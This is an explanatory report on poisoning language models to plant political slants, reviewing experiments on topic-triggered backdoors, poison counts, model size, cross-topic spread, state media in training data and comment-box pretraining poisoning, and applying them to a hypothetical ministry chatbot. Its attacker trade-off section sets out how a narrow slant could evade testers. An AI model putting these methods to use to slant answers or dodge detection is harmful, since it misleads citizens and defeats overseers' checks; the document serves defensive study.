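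The unpoisoned model scored 0.13 on all three topics. After the standard attack, the scores were 0.39 to 0.45 for Biden, 0.47 to 0.51 for OpenAI and 0.20 to 0.25 for abortion. The topics ranked in the same order as in the original study. But when Das and colleagues constructed the poisoned answers differently, the abortion score rose to between 0.46 and 0.52, about level with the other topics. Neither version of the attack lowered the models' scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects.

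Das and colleagues conclude that positive slants are hard to plant, since their best result lowered the negativity score only from 0.13 to 0.10. The drop may be small partly because any answer without negativity scores zero on their scale, so a neutral answer and a glowing one can get nearly the same score. They also found that the unpoisoned model assigned lower probability to the positive training answers than to the negative ones, which would make a positive slant harder to learn. Positive answers about abortion did increase on Alpaca, so planting a positive slant is at least possible.

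### How ordinary users set off the slant

Many earlier backdoors were triggered by a rare word or a particular string of characters. The attacker has to get that trigger into the input, because members of the public will almost never type it by accident. When the topic is the trigger, the user's own question sets off the behaviour. Everyone who asks the ministry about the rent bill would get a slanted answer, and these are the people the attacker wants to reach.

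The attacker therefore needs no access to the service after training. Yan and colleagues contrast this with attacks in which a malicious user tricks a model into breaking its rules, and with instructions hidden in retrieved documents, which someone could find in the input. They add that a developer who wanted to slant its own model would have reason to prefer poisoning to an explicit instruction in the system prompt, which can leak.

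A topic can work as a trigger without producing obvious errors because most political questions have many acceptable answers. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov noted that different people would summarise the same article differently and could all be right. An attacker can make the model favour some acceptable answers over others. Where only one answer is correct, as with the percentage in the rent bill, any planted change is an error.

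Yan and colleagues found that the effect of poisoning levelled off at a poisoning rate of about 1 per cent, probably because some of their questions left no room for criticism. One asked whom Biden had served as vice president, and another asked for Biden's main achievements. A ministry's chatbot would get many questions like the first, about dates, forms and eligibility, and a slant would have little effect on the answers.

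### From sentiment to the framing of a policy

Sentiment towards a politician is a rough substitute for the framing of a policy, but some of the sample answers that Yan and colleagues published do show framing. Asked about the effects of making abortion available through remote medical appointments, the unpoisoned model wrote about easier access, lower costs and fewer unsafe abortions. The negatively poisoned model wrote about medical complications, poorer care and a rise in the number of abortions. Both answers described what "could" happen, and GPT-4 rated both 8 out of 10 for quality. After reading such answers, Yan and colleagues judged that people would struggle to spot the bias without outside sources, but they did not test this on readers.

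Another sample shows that an answer can be negative about a politician and still support his policy goals. Asked about Biden's position on gun violence, the negatively poisoned model listed several of his proposals and added that critics consider them "not enough to effectively reduce gun violence". The answer scored −2 for sentiment towards Biden, but it favours stricter gun control. Poisoning could similarly make a model's answers more negative about a minister while strengthening their case for the minister's bill.

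Answers on some subjects also score negative without any bias. The unpoisoned Alpaca scored −3 for its answer about the long-term physical and psychological effects of abortion, a question that is likely to produce a list of harms. A sentiment score may also miss a change in which fact the model states first or which estimate it leaves out.

In *The Amplifying Mirror* (2026), researchers strengthened either a left-leaning or a right-leaning pattern in a model's internal activity while it answered the same question. The model cited an Economic Policy Institute study on benefits for about 41 million low-paid workers when pushed to the left, and a Cato Institute study on a yearly cost of $1,200 per family when pushed to the right. Its vocabulary also changed, and it sometimes invented quotations from real politicians. The experiment did not involve poisoning, but a poisoned model could in principle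 vary its answers in the same ways.

Several fine-tuning experiments have measured political positions more directly than Yan and colleagues did. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, trained Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on 1,000 slanted answers about one subject, such as immigration or guns. The answers avoided open political labels. GPT-4 then classified the models' responses as left, right or neutral, which gave each model a score of

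$$S = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left})$$

where each P is the share of responses in that class. S runs from −1 to 1, so the largest possible shift is 2, and some of the rightward shifts came close to it. Chen and colleagues compared GPT-4's classifications with those of three human annotators and found high agreement.

In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) trained three models towards each of five positions, from progressive left to conservative right, and tested them partly by having them vote on bills from the US Congress. Fine-tuning made the models much better at expressing the differences between these positions, while explicitly telling them which ideology to adopt added little.

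*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) comes closest to testing training data that slant through framing without stating falsehoods. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1, a commercial OpenAI model, on 200 economics answers written in dry academic prose. The answers were factually defensible and passed OpenAI's moderation, but leaned consistently left or right. An AI judge scored the political lean of the model's responses in each policy area, and Graham and colleagues subtracted the original model's score from the fine-tuned model's.

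After fine-tuning, responses shifted in the political direction of the training, including on subjects the training had not covered. Accuracy on a standard set of maths problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Even a version trained on supposedly balanced answers ended up politically to the right of the original model. An agency could therefore shift its model's politics with training data it believed to be neutral.

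These studies measure which side an answer takes. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead measured how answers are framed. They made the same request about matched left-wing and right-wing topics, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and an AI judge compared the two answers. The judge used a list of 38 techniques in seven categories, including adding caveats to only one side and blaming an institution for harm in one answer but only extremists in the other.

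A higher score means more equal treatment. Phan and colleagues tested seven leading commercial and open models, which scored between 25.2 and 47.4 per cent. By this measure, models that nobody is known to have poisoned already frame the two sides quite differently. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to treat the sides more equally, using about 500 prompts for framing and another 500 for helpfulness. Its framing score rose from 20.9 to 61.5 per cent.

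Fine-tuning can therefore change framing as well as sentiment. Phan and colleagues trained towards balance. An attacker could presumably train away from it, but they did not test that. None of these experiments trained a model to slant its answers on a single bill and then measured the framing in this way. Phan and colleagues' method would also need adapting, because a rent bill has no natural counterpart on the other side. A tester could instead ask for the arguments for and against the bill, and compare how well the model makes each case.

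Refusal is a cruder way to omit information. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) describes poisoned training data that make a model refuse questions on one subject while it works normally on others. One possible target is the Democratic Party's healthcare policy. A citizen could then get a full account of another party's plan but a refusal when asking about the Democrats' plan. However, users notice refusals quickly, as America.gov showed.

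The wording of a test question can also change a model's apparent position. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) replaced contested terms in political questions without changing their substance. Models with downloadable weights switched sides in 16.9 per cent of the matched question pairs, and closed models in 4.2 per cent. A tester who words the questions differently for two versions of a model could therefore mistake the effect of the wording for a planted slant.

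### Telling the model to be unbiased

An agency that suspected a slant might add an instruction to be neutral. Yan and colleagues tested this by adding to every question a sentence that asked for an accurate, unbiased answer. The added sentence had almost no effect on the sentiment of the poisoned Alpaca's answers.

The neutrality instruction worked better on a larger model, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Yan and colleagues poisoned this model through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service, after which 29 per cent of its answers about Biden were negative, compared with 0.5 per cent for the unpoisoned model. The instruction cut the rate to 12 per cent, removing about three fifths of the increase.

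The difference probably comes from how well each model follows instructions. Alpaca had also responded weakly when openly told to be negative, so there was little reason to expect a request for neutrality to do more. Today's models follow instructions far better than either of these, so a neutrality instruction might remove more of a planted slant. But a model learns what counts as a neutral answer from its training, and poisoned examples may have changed that for the target topic.

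Tests on newer, unpoisoned models suggest that asking a model to avoid bias does little to change its political preferences. In *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025), researchers asked models to choose between different countries' accounts of events. Adding a request to avoid bias and stereotypes changed the results for GPT-4o mini and the Russian model GigaChat-Max by less than 2 per cent, and GPT-4o mini still strongly preferred the American account.

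Even an instruction that made the answers more balanced could make them less useful. Phan and colleagues point out that a model can score well on equal framing just by hedging everything it says about both sides, so they scored helpfulness separately. A tenant who asks about the rent bill could get an answer that scores as balanced but contains little of what they wanted to know.

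## What decides how large the shift is and whether it spreads

Suppose the housing ministry fine-tunes a model on 20,000 examples, 50 of which an attacker wrote. The poisoning rate is 0.25 per cent. Virtual prompt injection turned 40 per cent of a chatbot's answers about Joe Biden negative at a lower rate, 0.1 per cent. Whether the 50 examples tilt the ministry model's answers on the rent bill, and whether the tilt spreads to other topics, depends on how the attacker wrote them, how the ministry trains the model and perhaps the model's size.

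### The number of poisoned examples

Earlier work on poisoned pretraining data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks harder as training sets grow. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. Their poisoned documents trained a model to produce gibberish after a certain string of characters. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens.

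Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to the ministry's situation. Using OpenAI's fine-tuning service, they trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch from English to German whenever a nonsense phrase appeared. The training sets contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. In all three, the attack's success rate passed 80 per cent between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, so a hundredfold increase in clean data hardly protected the model. Results were similar for Llama-3.1-8B when the trigger made it comply with harmful requests.

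For the GPT-3.5 runs, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

$$\text{success rate} = \left(\frac{2}{n}\right)^{0.9^{\beta}}$$

where n is the total number of examples and β the number of poisoned ones. Each additional poisoned example shrinks the exponent by a tenth, while n has only a weak effect once β is large. With 50 poisoned examples, the predicted success rate is 97 per cent in a set of 1,000 and 95 per cent in a set of 100,000. In the ministry's set of 20,000, halving the poison to 25 examples would cut the prediction from 95 to 52 per cent, and 10 examples would succeed only 4 per cent of the time.

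The formula somewhat underestimates how many poisoned examples an attacker needs. It reaches 80 per cent at about 35 poisoned examples in a set of 20,000, but more were needed in the actual runs. Souly and colleagues warn that small changes to the data could have produced a different equation.

Training settings affected the attack's success more than the amount of honest data did. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the weights, and raising it sixteenfold cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80 per cent success from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when scattered through the training set. When they all came at the start, later training on clean examples mostly erased their effect. In another test, about 100 examples of the correct behaviour brought the attack's success rate on a poisoned GPT-3.5 below 30 per cent. A ministry that regularly retrains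 its model on honest answers might therefore weaken a planted slant without knowing it was there.

All these planted behaviours are much simpler than a policy slant. A reply is either in German or not, but a slanted answer about rent differs from a fair one only in emphasis. Souly and colleagues leave open whether complex behaviours need more examples. Research from 2026 on one covert kind of poison found that the share of poisoned examples in the training data mattered, not their number.

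The effect of the poison also depends on whether honest examples contain the trigger. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the nonsense phrase appeared only in poisoned examples, so no honest example contradicted the poison. At the ministry, the trigger is the rent bill itself, so honest answers about the bill would dilute the poison. With 450 honest answers, the poison makes up 10 per cent of the training examples about the bill, and with only 10 it makes up 83 per cent. The total is 20,000 in both cases, so the ministry may learn very little from it.

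### Model size and the design of the poison

In 2024 the evidence suggested that larger models were easier to poison. Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 open models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights for *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, a study led by the research non-profit FAR.AI. For the political dataset, one of three, they had Claude 3 write 150 questions about Biden and answer them as a Fox News personality might, then kept 50 questions for testing. They mixed the slanted answers with passages from books to make training sets of 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5 to 2 per cent) were poisoned.

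Another model scored each answer from −1 (as persuasive and specific as possible in Biden's favour) to 1 (the same against Biden). Bowen and colleagues then estimated how the learned bias varied with size inside each family of models:

$$\text{learned bias} = \alpha_s + \beta \log N$$

Here N is the number of weights, and α_s is the starting level for each model family s. After five passes through the data, β was 0.040, with a p-value of 0.022. If the logarithm is natural, a model ten times larger learned about 0.09 points more bias, a small difference on a two-point scale. After one pass, the estimate was about half as large and could easily have been due to chance.

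The pattern reversed in Google's Gemma 2 family, where larger models learned less political bias than smaller ones, and this trend was too strong to dismiss as noise. Bowen and colleagues suggest that the smallest Gemma 2 may have been unusually vulnerable, which could explain the trend even if the larger ones were not unusually robust.

They also tested commercial models, and both GPT-4 and GPT-4o came close to the maximum bias score. OpenAI's automated checks rejected a version of GPT-4o trained only on the book passages but accepted all four versions trained on the same passages plus slanted answers about Biden. In their 2024 work on ideological manipulation, Chen and colleagues likewise found GPT-3.5 easier to shift than the smaller Llama-2-7B.

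*PoisonForge*, a benchmark from May 2026, found different results. Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights, adding 10 poisoned examples to 1,000 ordinary ones. The poisoned examples were meant to make a model mention a chosen year, animal, place or person whenever it wrote a poem or a story. In their most vulnerable configuration, 11 of the 12 models did so more than 70 per cent of the time. The average across all configurations of the main task, writing a poem from a title, was 38.8 per cent.

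The gap between those figures comes from the choices that Sun and colleagues varied. These are their average success rates:

| What they varied | Lower success | Higher success |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of a fixed target in each poisoned example | 26.0% with one | 57.7% with five |
| Length of the text the model had to write | 11.4% at 1,000 words | 33.7% at 100 words |
| Training method | 4.7% when training all the weights | 43.1% when training an adapter |
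| Which tokens counted in the loss | 17.7% for the whole text | 38.6% for the response only |

Across 864 configurations, model size was almost unrelated to success once the other factors were controlled for. Its partial correlation with success was 0.05, compared with 0.37 for the number of mentions and −0.40 for length.

The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Bowen and colleagues compared models within each family and found that size had a small effect. Sun and colleagues pooled five families, so differences between families could have hidden an effect that small. Their two largest models also came from the same family, Qwen-2, where average success on the poem task rose from 30.1 per cent at 3 billion weights to 52.2 per cent at 14 billion, then fell to 47.6 per cent at 32 billion. Size may well matter a little, but an agency would gain much less safety by picking a small model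 than by controlling how its contractor writes the training examples and trains on them.

Sun and colleagues attribute the adapter result to adapters concentrating the poison's influence in a small number of weights. But they trained the adapters with a learning rate ten times higher than the one they used for full fine-tuning, and Souly and colleagues found that a higher learning rate alone makes poison more effective. The learning rate may therefore explain some of the gap between adapters and full fine-tuning. The gap would still concern an agency, because people usually train adapters at higher rates.

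Placing a word in a poem is also very different from slanting a policy answer. However, one result suggests that models can learn something more general than a specific word. When the target was any year from a list of 56, the 10 poisoned examples contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. With people's names, they mostly repeated the two or three they had seen. A habit like "put the cost to landlords first" might generalize more as the years did than as the names did, though nobody has tested this.

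Another of their findings favours the ministry. The attack succeeded most often when the model wrote from a three-word title, and its success rate fell to 12.3 per cent on a task whose inputs averaged 56 words. A longer input leaves the model less freedom, so a chatbot that answers from several retrieved passages, which total far more than 56 words, may be harder to poison. However, choosing which of two retrieved estimates to put first departs less from the input than inserting an unrelated name, so long inputs may protect less against that kind of change.

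### How a slant reaches other topics

The Biden attack barely affected answers about other politicians, but other experiments have found that a slant trained on one subject spreads to others. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, built a set of about 6,000 questions on six subjects (crime and guns, the economy, gender, immigration, race, and science), each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer. Before training a model on one subject, they removed every question that touched on another, but the slant still spread. After training on right-leaning answers about race, GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science. As few as 100 slanted examples shifted a model on several subjects, and the effect persisted when slanted examples made up only 2 per cent of the training data.

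Graham and colleagues found that fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on their 200 economics answers also shifted its responses on criminal justice, the environment, and everyday matters such as food and holidays. Responses to questions with no political associations, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious, barely moved. This suggests that fine-tuning had shifted the model's politics rather than just making it more opinionated. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the AI judge with forced choices between two options, which a program can score by matching letters.

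Their explanation is that the model infers what kind of person would write such answers and then answers other questions as that person might. One comparison supports this. When they put five training examples in the original model's prompt, without fine-tuning, its answers moved in the same direction but less far. The original model therefore already associated a style of economics with views on crime, and fine-tuning strengthened the association. When they rewrote the same economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone, the shift spread less, perhaps because that tone suggests an assistant more than a person with political views.

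Fine-tuning on data unrelated to politics can still shift a model's political answers. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour sports teams from the American coasts and another to favour teams from the South. Both copies then answered nine political questions on a scale from 0 to 9. The original model had put at least 95 per cent of its probability on a single digit for all but one question. The fine-tuned copies spread their answers more widely, and in some cases the centre of the distribution also moved.

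A multiple-choice test can detect a shift that a tenant reading the model's ordinary prose would not notice. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) trained a model to match the public's multiple-choice answers to Pew Research Center surveys, one topic at a time. Training on nearly any topic brought the model's multiple-choice answers closer to the public's on the other topics, but its free-form answers did not visibly change. Part of the gain may have come from the model learning how survey answers are usually distributed.

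### General and topic-specific neurons

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, looked inside the model for the cause. They worked with neurons, the small units in a network's layers that each produce a number, called an activation, for every token. For each of Chen and colleagues' six subjects, they trained one left-leaning and one right-leaning copy of a model, ran both copies on the same text and scored every neuron i by how much its activation differed:

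$$D_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left(a_i^{\text{right}}[j] - a_i^{\text{left}}[j]\right)^2}$$

T is the number of response tokens, and a_i[j] is the neuron's activation at token j. They kept the highest-scoring 5 per cent of neurons for each subject. They called the neurons kept for all six subjects general political neurons (about 4.35 per cent of the total) and the rest topic-specific neurons (about 0.65 per cent).

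Those two shares add up to 5 per cent because that was the cutoff, so they do not measure how much of a model is "political". The overlap is more informative. About 87 per cent of the neurons that mattered most for one subject also mattered most for the other five. The label "topic-specific" is a little loose, since it covers any neuron that missed the cutoff for even one subject.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether these neurons cause the slant by copying the neurons' activations from a right-leaning model into the original model while it was writing. Copying the activations of the general neurons moved the original model's answers to the right on every subject, while copying those of the neurons for one subject mainly moved answers on that subject. The experiment worked in four models from the Llama and Qwen families.

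This suggests a remedy, which they call InhibitFT: freeze the general neurons during fine-tuning, so that training can change only the others. They measured the remaining spread as

$$R = \sqrt{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i \neq j}\left(S_i^{\text{after}} - S_i^{\text{before}}\right)^2}$$

where j is the subject they trained on, and S_i is the model's score on each other subject, from −1 (left) to 1 (right). R is therefore a typical shift on the five subjects that were absent from training. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B after right-leaning training:

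| Subject of the training | Spread after ordinary fine-tuning | Spread with InhibitFT |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Race | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Economy | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| Immigration | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Science | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Average | 0.63 | 0.42 |

Zhang and colleagues report an average reduction of about 20 per cent. For this model, that figure matches the absolute fall in average spread of 0.21 points, but the relative fall was a third. Across the four models, the relative fall was 33 to 40 per cent. Freezing the same number of randomly chosen neurons did not help. Freezing too many neurons, with a cutoff of 25 per cent, brought back most of the spread.

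InhibitFT suits an honest agency that wants to train a model on one subject without changing its answers on others. It is a poor defence against poisoning because it leaves the shift on the trained subject intact. A ministry that used it on a poisoned training set would still get slanted answers about the rent bill, and would see fewer of the side effects on other subjects that might have alerted a tester.

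### Fifty poisoned examples among 20,000

No study has tested the ministry's case directly. Applied to it, the existing results give these predictions:

| Evidence | Prediction for 50 poisoned examples in 20,000 | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Nearly as effective as 50 in 1,000, with a success rate of 86% (Llama formula) or 95% (GPT-3.5 formula) | Simple behaviours and a trigger absent from honest data |
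| Virtual prompt injection | Roughly 40% of open-ended answers on the topic slanted, with little spread | One small model from 2023 and few honest examples on the topic |
| Bowen and colleagues | A measurable slant, slightly larger in bigger models | Nothing tested below a rate of 0.5% |
| Sun and colleagues | Anything from almost no effect to a strong one, depending on the wording and the training method | Planted words, not opinions |
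| Chen and colleagues | Any slant that appears also reaches other subjects | Nothing tested this low; their smallest sets had 100 examples or 2% |

The clearest disagreement is over whether the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples or on their share of the training data. The ministry's 50 examples equal the number in Bowen and colleagues' 1 per cent setting, but its poisoning rate is only half of the lowest they tried. The ministry should expect something like their result at 1 per cent if the number matters, and less than their result at 0.5 per cent if the share does. An experiment could test this by keeping the 50 poisoned examples and adding 60,000 honest ones on unrelated subjects, which would lower the rate to about 0.06 per cent. Souly and colleagues' GPT-3.5 formula predicts practically no change in the slant, while a rule based on share predicts a much weaker one.

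There is stronger evidence that the effect depends on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Direct tests over a hundredfold range of dataset sizes support this, and the virtual prompt injection result is consistent with it. A rate of 0.25 per cent should therefore not reassure the ministry. It most needs to know how many of its 20,000 examples are honest answers about the rent bill, but none of these experiments varied that number systematically.

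The predictions also differ on model size and on spread. Replacing an 8-billion-parameter model with a 70-billion one would make the slant slightly worse according to Bowen and colleagues, but would make no reliable difference according to Sun and colleagues. Neither result is a good reason to choose one model over another. The disagreement on spread matters more, because how far the slant spreads affects whether anyone would notice it.

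### The attacker's trade-off

A broad slant is easy to plant, since about a hundred one-sided answers can be enough and the attacker need not specify where the slant should stop. But it is also easier to detect, because it affects more answers. Suppose a slant on the rent bill moves the relevant answers by 15 percentage points and also spreads to a fifth of the questions in a general test. The average then moves by 3 points, and a tester needs roughly 4,250 answers from each version to detect the shift. If only one question in a hundred were affected, the tester would need 1.7 million. A broad slant can also produce answers whose slant is obvious. When Graham and colleagues asked their right-trained model open questions about social groups, 28 per cent of its replies contained extreme views, while none of the original model's did.

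A narrow slant avoids this exposure, but the attacker has to teach the model which subjects to leave unaffected. *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* did this by mixing ordinary answers about comparable groups with the poisoned refusals. When 2 per cent of the training data was poisoned, Llama-2-7B refused 68 per cent of questions on the targeted subjects. At higher poisoning rates, the models in the study refused only about 2 per cent of questions on unrelated subjects. Planting a loyalty that activates only under certain conditions has also taken a larger training set than planting an unconditional one.

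Some attacks stay narrow with little extra effort. Sun and colleagues' planted words appeared in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks after just 10 poisoned examples, and the Biden attack mostly affected answers about Biden. Both attacks had a clearly bounded target, either a type of writing task or a named person. A rent bill has no such boundary, because arguments about it draw on views about markets, property and regulation that also apply to other policies. Poisoned answers that argue against the cap on principle would probably also shift the model's answers on energy prices or minimum wages. Poisoned answers that only put the lost homes before the monthly saving are less ideological, and their effect might stay limited to the rent bill, but they would also influence readers less.

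How far the shift spreads also depends on the attacker's access. An outsider who slips 50 examples into a public dataset cannot choose the honest examples around them, so they have little control over the spread. A contractor who assembles the whole training set can add fair answers on neighbouring subjects until only answers about the rent bill are affected. A contractor who also runs the training could use InhibitFT to limit the spread. Testing the ministry's model on energy prices and minimum wages would therefore be more likely to expose the outsider's attack than the contractor's.

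## Influence that enters through the public web

An attacker who cannot access a supplier's or an agency's training data can still publish text online and wait for the supplier to collect it. Suppliers take much of their pretraining data from the web, often through Common Crawl, a free archive that held more than 250 billion pages by early 2024. Text that gets through a supplier's filters helps shape the base model. An agency that buys the model also gets that text's influence, however carefully it chooses its own fine-tuning examples.

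Text on the web can also influence a chatbot without any training, because many chatbots search the web when a user asks a question. Press reports often describe both routes as "training" or "poisoning" a chatbot, but they require different responses.

| | Through training | Through live search |
|---|---|---|
| When the text takes effect | When the supplier next trains a model on it, often months later | Once the search index includes the page |
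| How long the effect lasts | As long as the model stays in use, even if the page disappears | Until the page drops out of the search results |
| What the user can see | Nothing that points to the source | Often a link to the page |
| What happens if the agency turns search off | The slant remains | The slant disappears |
| What the agency can do | Choose another model or try to correct this one | Limit the search to approved pages |

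### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models*, published in *Nature* in May 2026, provides the strongest evidence that ordinary web text already biases commercial models. In six studies, Waight, Yang and colleagues test whether governments that control the press at home also influence models built in other countries.

The broadest of the six is an audit of 37 countries. At least 70 per cent of the speakers of each country's national language live there, so most text in the language probably comes from a single media system. The researchers put nearly 5,000 questions about these countries, their leaders and their institutions to two OpenAI and two Anthropic models, once in the national language and once in English. An AI judge chose the answer that reflected better on the country. Where press freedom was low, the national-language answer tended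 to be more favourable. Where it was highest, the two answers were about equally favourable, or the English one was slightly more so.

This result is a correlation. The researchers ruled out some other explanations by showing that the pattern was specific to questions about the country itself and held when they replaced English with Spanish or Chinese. But countries with little press freedom differ from others in many ways, and their citizens may write favourably about the government out of conviction or fear, without copying state media. The other five studies therefore trace the mechanism in one country, China.

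The researchers first looked for state media in a training set. They collected about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. Newspapers had printed most of them on the central government's orders, and the rest came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers then compared these articles with about 190 million Chinese-language pages in CulturaX, an open training set derived from Common Crawl. About 3.1 million pages, or 1.64 per cent, shared long runs of words with the state's articles. Among pages that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent, depending on the keyword.

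There are 41 times as many matching pages as pages from Chinese Wikipedia's own site, or 12 times as many after counting copies of Wikipedia's text on other sites in the same way. Only 12 per cent of the matching pages came from a known government or news site. A supplier that blocked official Chinese sites would therefore still collect most of this material from the blogs, forums and company pages that had copied it.

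OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data, so the researchers tested the companies' models for memorised text. They gave the models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of these phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they did for common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The models had probably seen the state's wording in training, but this does not show that the wording changed their answers.

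### The training experiment

To test for that effect, Waight and colleagues took Llama 2 13B, an open model originally trained on very little Chinese, and further pretrained separate copies on up to 64,000 documents of one kind: state-scripted news, other state-controlled news on similar topics and dates, or general Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same English instruction tuning and asked it 144 questions in Chinese about China.

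GPT-4o judged how often each copy's answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra pretraining. A share of 50 per cent would mean no change. All three kinds of text raised this share, and scripted news raised it most, to almost 80 per cent after only 6,400 documents. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the version without extra pretraining and the copy trained on general web pages both answered that it is, while the copy trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy. The shift also appeared in other languages, most strongly in those that share written characters with simplified Chinese, such as Japanese.

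This is the only one of the six studies that varies the training data and holds the rest constant, so only it shows state media causing a slant. It does not show how large the effect is in a commercial model, because the added documents came at the end of pretraining, when text tends to have more influence, and the model was trained on hardly any other Chinese text that could dilute them.

### Chinese and English prompts

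If Chinese state media influences commercial models, the influence should be strongest when users write in Chinese. Waight and colleagues tested this using GPT-3.5's answers from November 2023 to 70 questions about China, each asked in Chinese and English. They translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare each pair without knowing which answer came from the Chinese prompt. On average, 75.3 per cent of the assistants chose the answer to the Chinese prompt as more favourable to China. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8 per cent, which is no better than guessing.

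The 75 per cent figure comes from comparing pairs of answers, and the assistants could prefer an answer that was only slightly warmer. It therefore does not mean that three quarters of the Chinese answers praised the government. Because the researchers chose the language of each prompt, they can say that language changed the answer, but not why. Chinese-language text could be more favourable to China than English text for reasons unrelated to the state. The training experiment is partial evidence against this explanation, because general Chinese web pages affected the model less than scripted news did.

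AI judges found the same pattern in newer models and in answers to questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The larger model in each family showed the bigger gap between languages. Chinese-prompted answers were the more favourable ones 88.2 per cent of the time for Claude Opus and 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet, and 84.0 per cent for GPT-4o and 72.6 per cent for GPT-3.5. These models are all old now, but Waight and colleagues have since replicated the memorisation test, the language comparison and the 37-country audit on the newest models available when the paper came out.

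A ministry that uses a single model to serve people in several languages could therefore give them answers with different political emphasis. A tester who checked only the English answers would miss the difference.

### Institutional influence and deliberate attacks

None of this has been proven to be an attack. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional. In their view, the Chinese state wrote its articles for Chinese readers, and suppliers collected them because they were free and plentiful. Independent newspapers increasingly put their work behind paywalls or sue to keep it out of training data, so state media make up a larger share of what remains. Censorship has a similar effect because it removes critical text before anyone can collect it.

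The researchers compared answers from DeepSeek-R1, a model from a Chinese company, with GPT-4o's and found DeepSeek's more favourable to China for 99 per cent of the questions. They did not separate the effects of DeepSeek's training data from those of Chinese regulation, but the gap suggests that a government can influence a model much more through authority over its developer than by publishing text.

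State media seems to make a model friendlier to a whole government, its leaders and even its allies, since answers to Chinese prompts also favoured Russia and North Korea in several models. An attacker who wanted to tilt answers about one rent bill would need a more targeted method. Waight and colleagues expect institutions to influence models most when they publish a great deal on a subject, phrase the key ideas consistently, and write in a language that has little other text online and is spoken mainly in one country. Their small additional study of vaccination schedules in 41 versions suggests that public health bodies can influence models this way too.

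A housing ministry in a small country might meet all three conditions without trying. If its press office describes the rent cap as "protecting households" in every release, and local papers copy the releases, a later base model may learn the phrase as the normal way to describe the cap.

### From a comment box to a training set

A deliberate attacker usually has no national press to command. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied a cheaper method, in which automated accounts post comments on other people's websites. They estimated the probability that a comment aimed at a randomly chosen page would end up in a pretraining set:

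$$P(\text{included}) = \underbrace{0.034}_{\text{page has comments}} \times \underbrace{0.719}_{\text{survives extraction}} \times \underbrace{0.055}_{\text{survives filtering}} \approx 0.0013$$

The first factor comes from a scan of 181,857 pages in a recent Common Crawl release, of which 3.4 per cent had a comment section. For the second, the researchers replaced the real comments in saved copies of such pages with planted ones, each a question and answer of about 38 words. They posted nothing on live websites. The software that extracts a page's text, discarding menus and other clutter, kept 71.9 per cent of the planted comments.

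The third factor combines three filters from Dolma 3, an open pretraining dataset. Rules on length, repetition and similar features passed 28.8 per cent of the pages, an English-language check passed 40.4 per cent of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1 per cent of the remainder, so 5.5 per cent passed all three. The rate for pages with their original comments was only slightly higher, at 7.2 per cent, which indicates that most rejections were due to the pages themselves rather than the planted text.

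Graf and colleagues point out that the result, 0.13 per cent, exceeds Wikipedia's 0.067 per cent share of the documents in Dolma 3. But the comparison overstates the attacker's influence, because 0.13 per cent of the dataset would contain planted text only if the attacker had tried every page in the crawl.

To place *n* surviving comments, an attacker has to try about *n*/0.0013 pages. In earlier experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a gibberish backdoor. Placing that many comments would mean trying roughly 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post between 6,000 and 7,000 comments, which automated accounts could easily do.

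The true probability could be lower or higher for several reasons. Some sites with visible comments also require a login or block automated posting, which researchers can't detect by scanning saved pages. Commercial suppliers use their own crawlers and filters, but Graf and colleagues tested only one open dataset. Online advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but that text loads separately and never appeared in the plain text that the researchers extracted.

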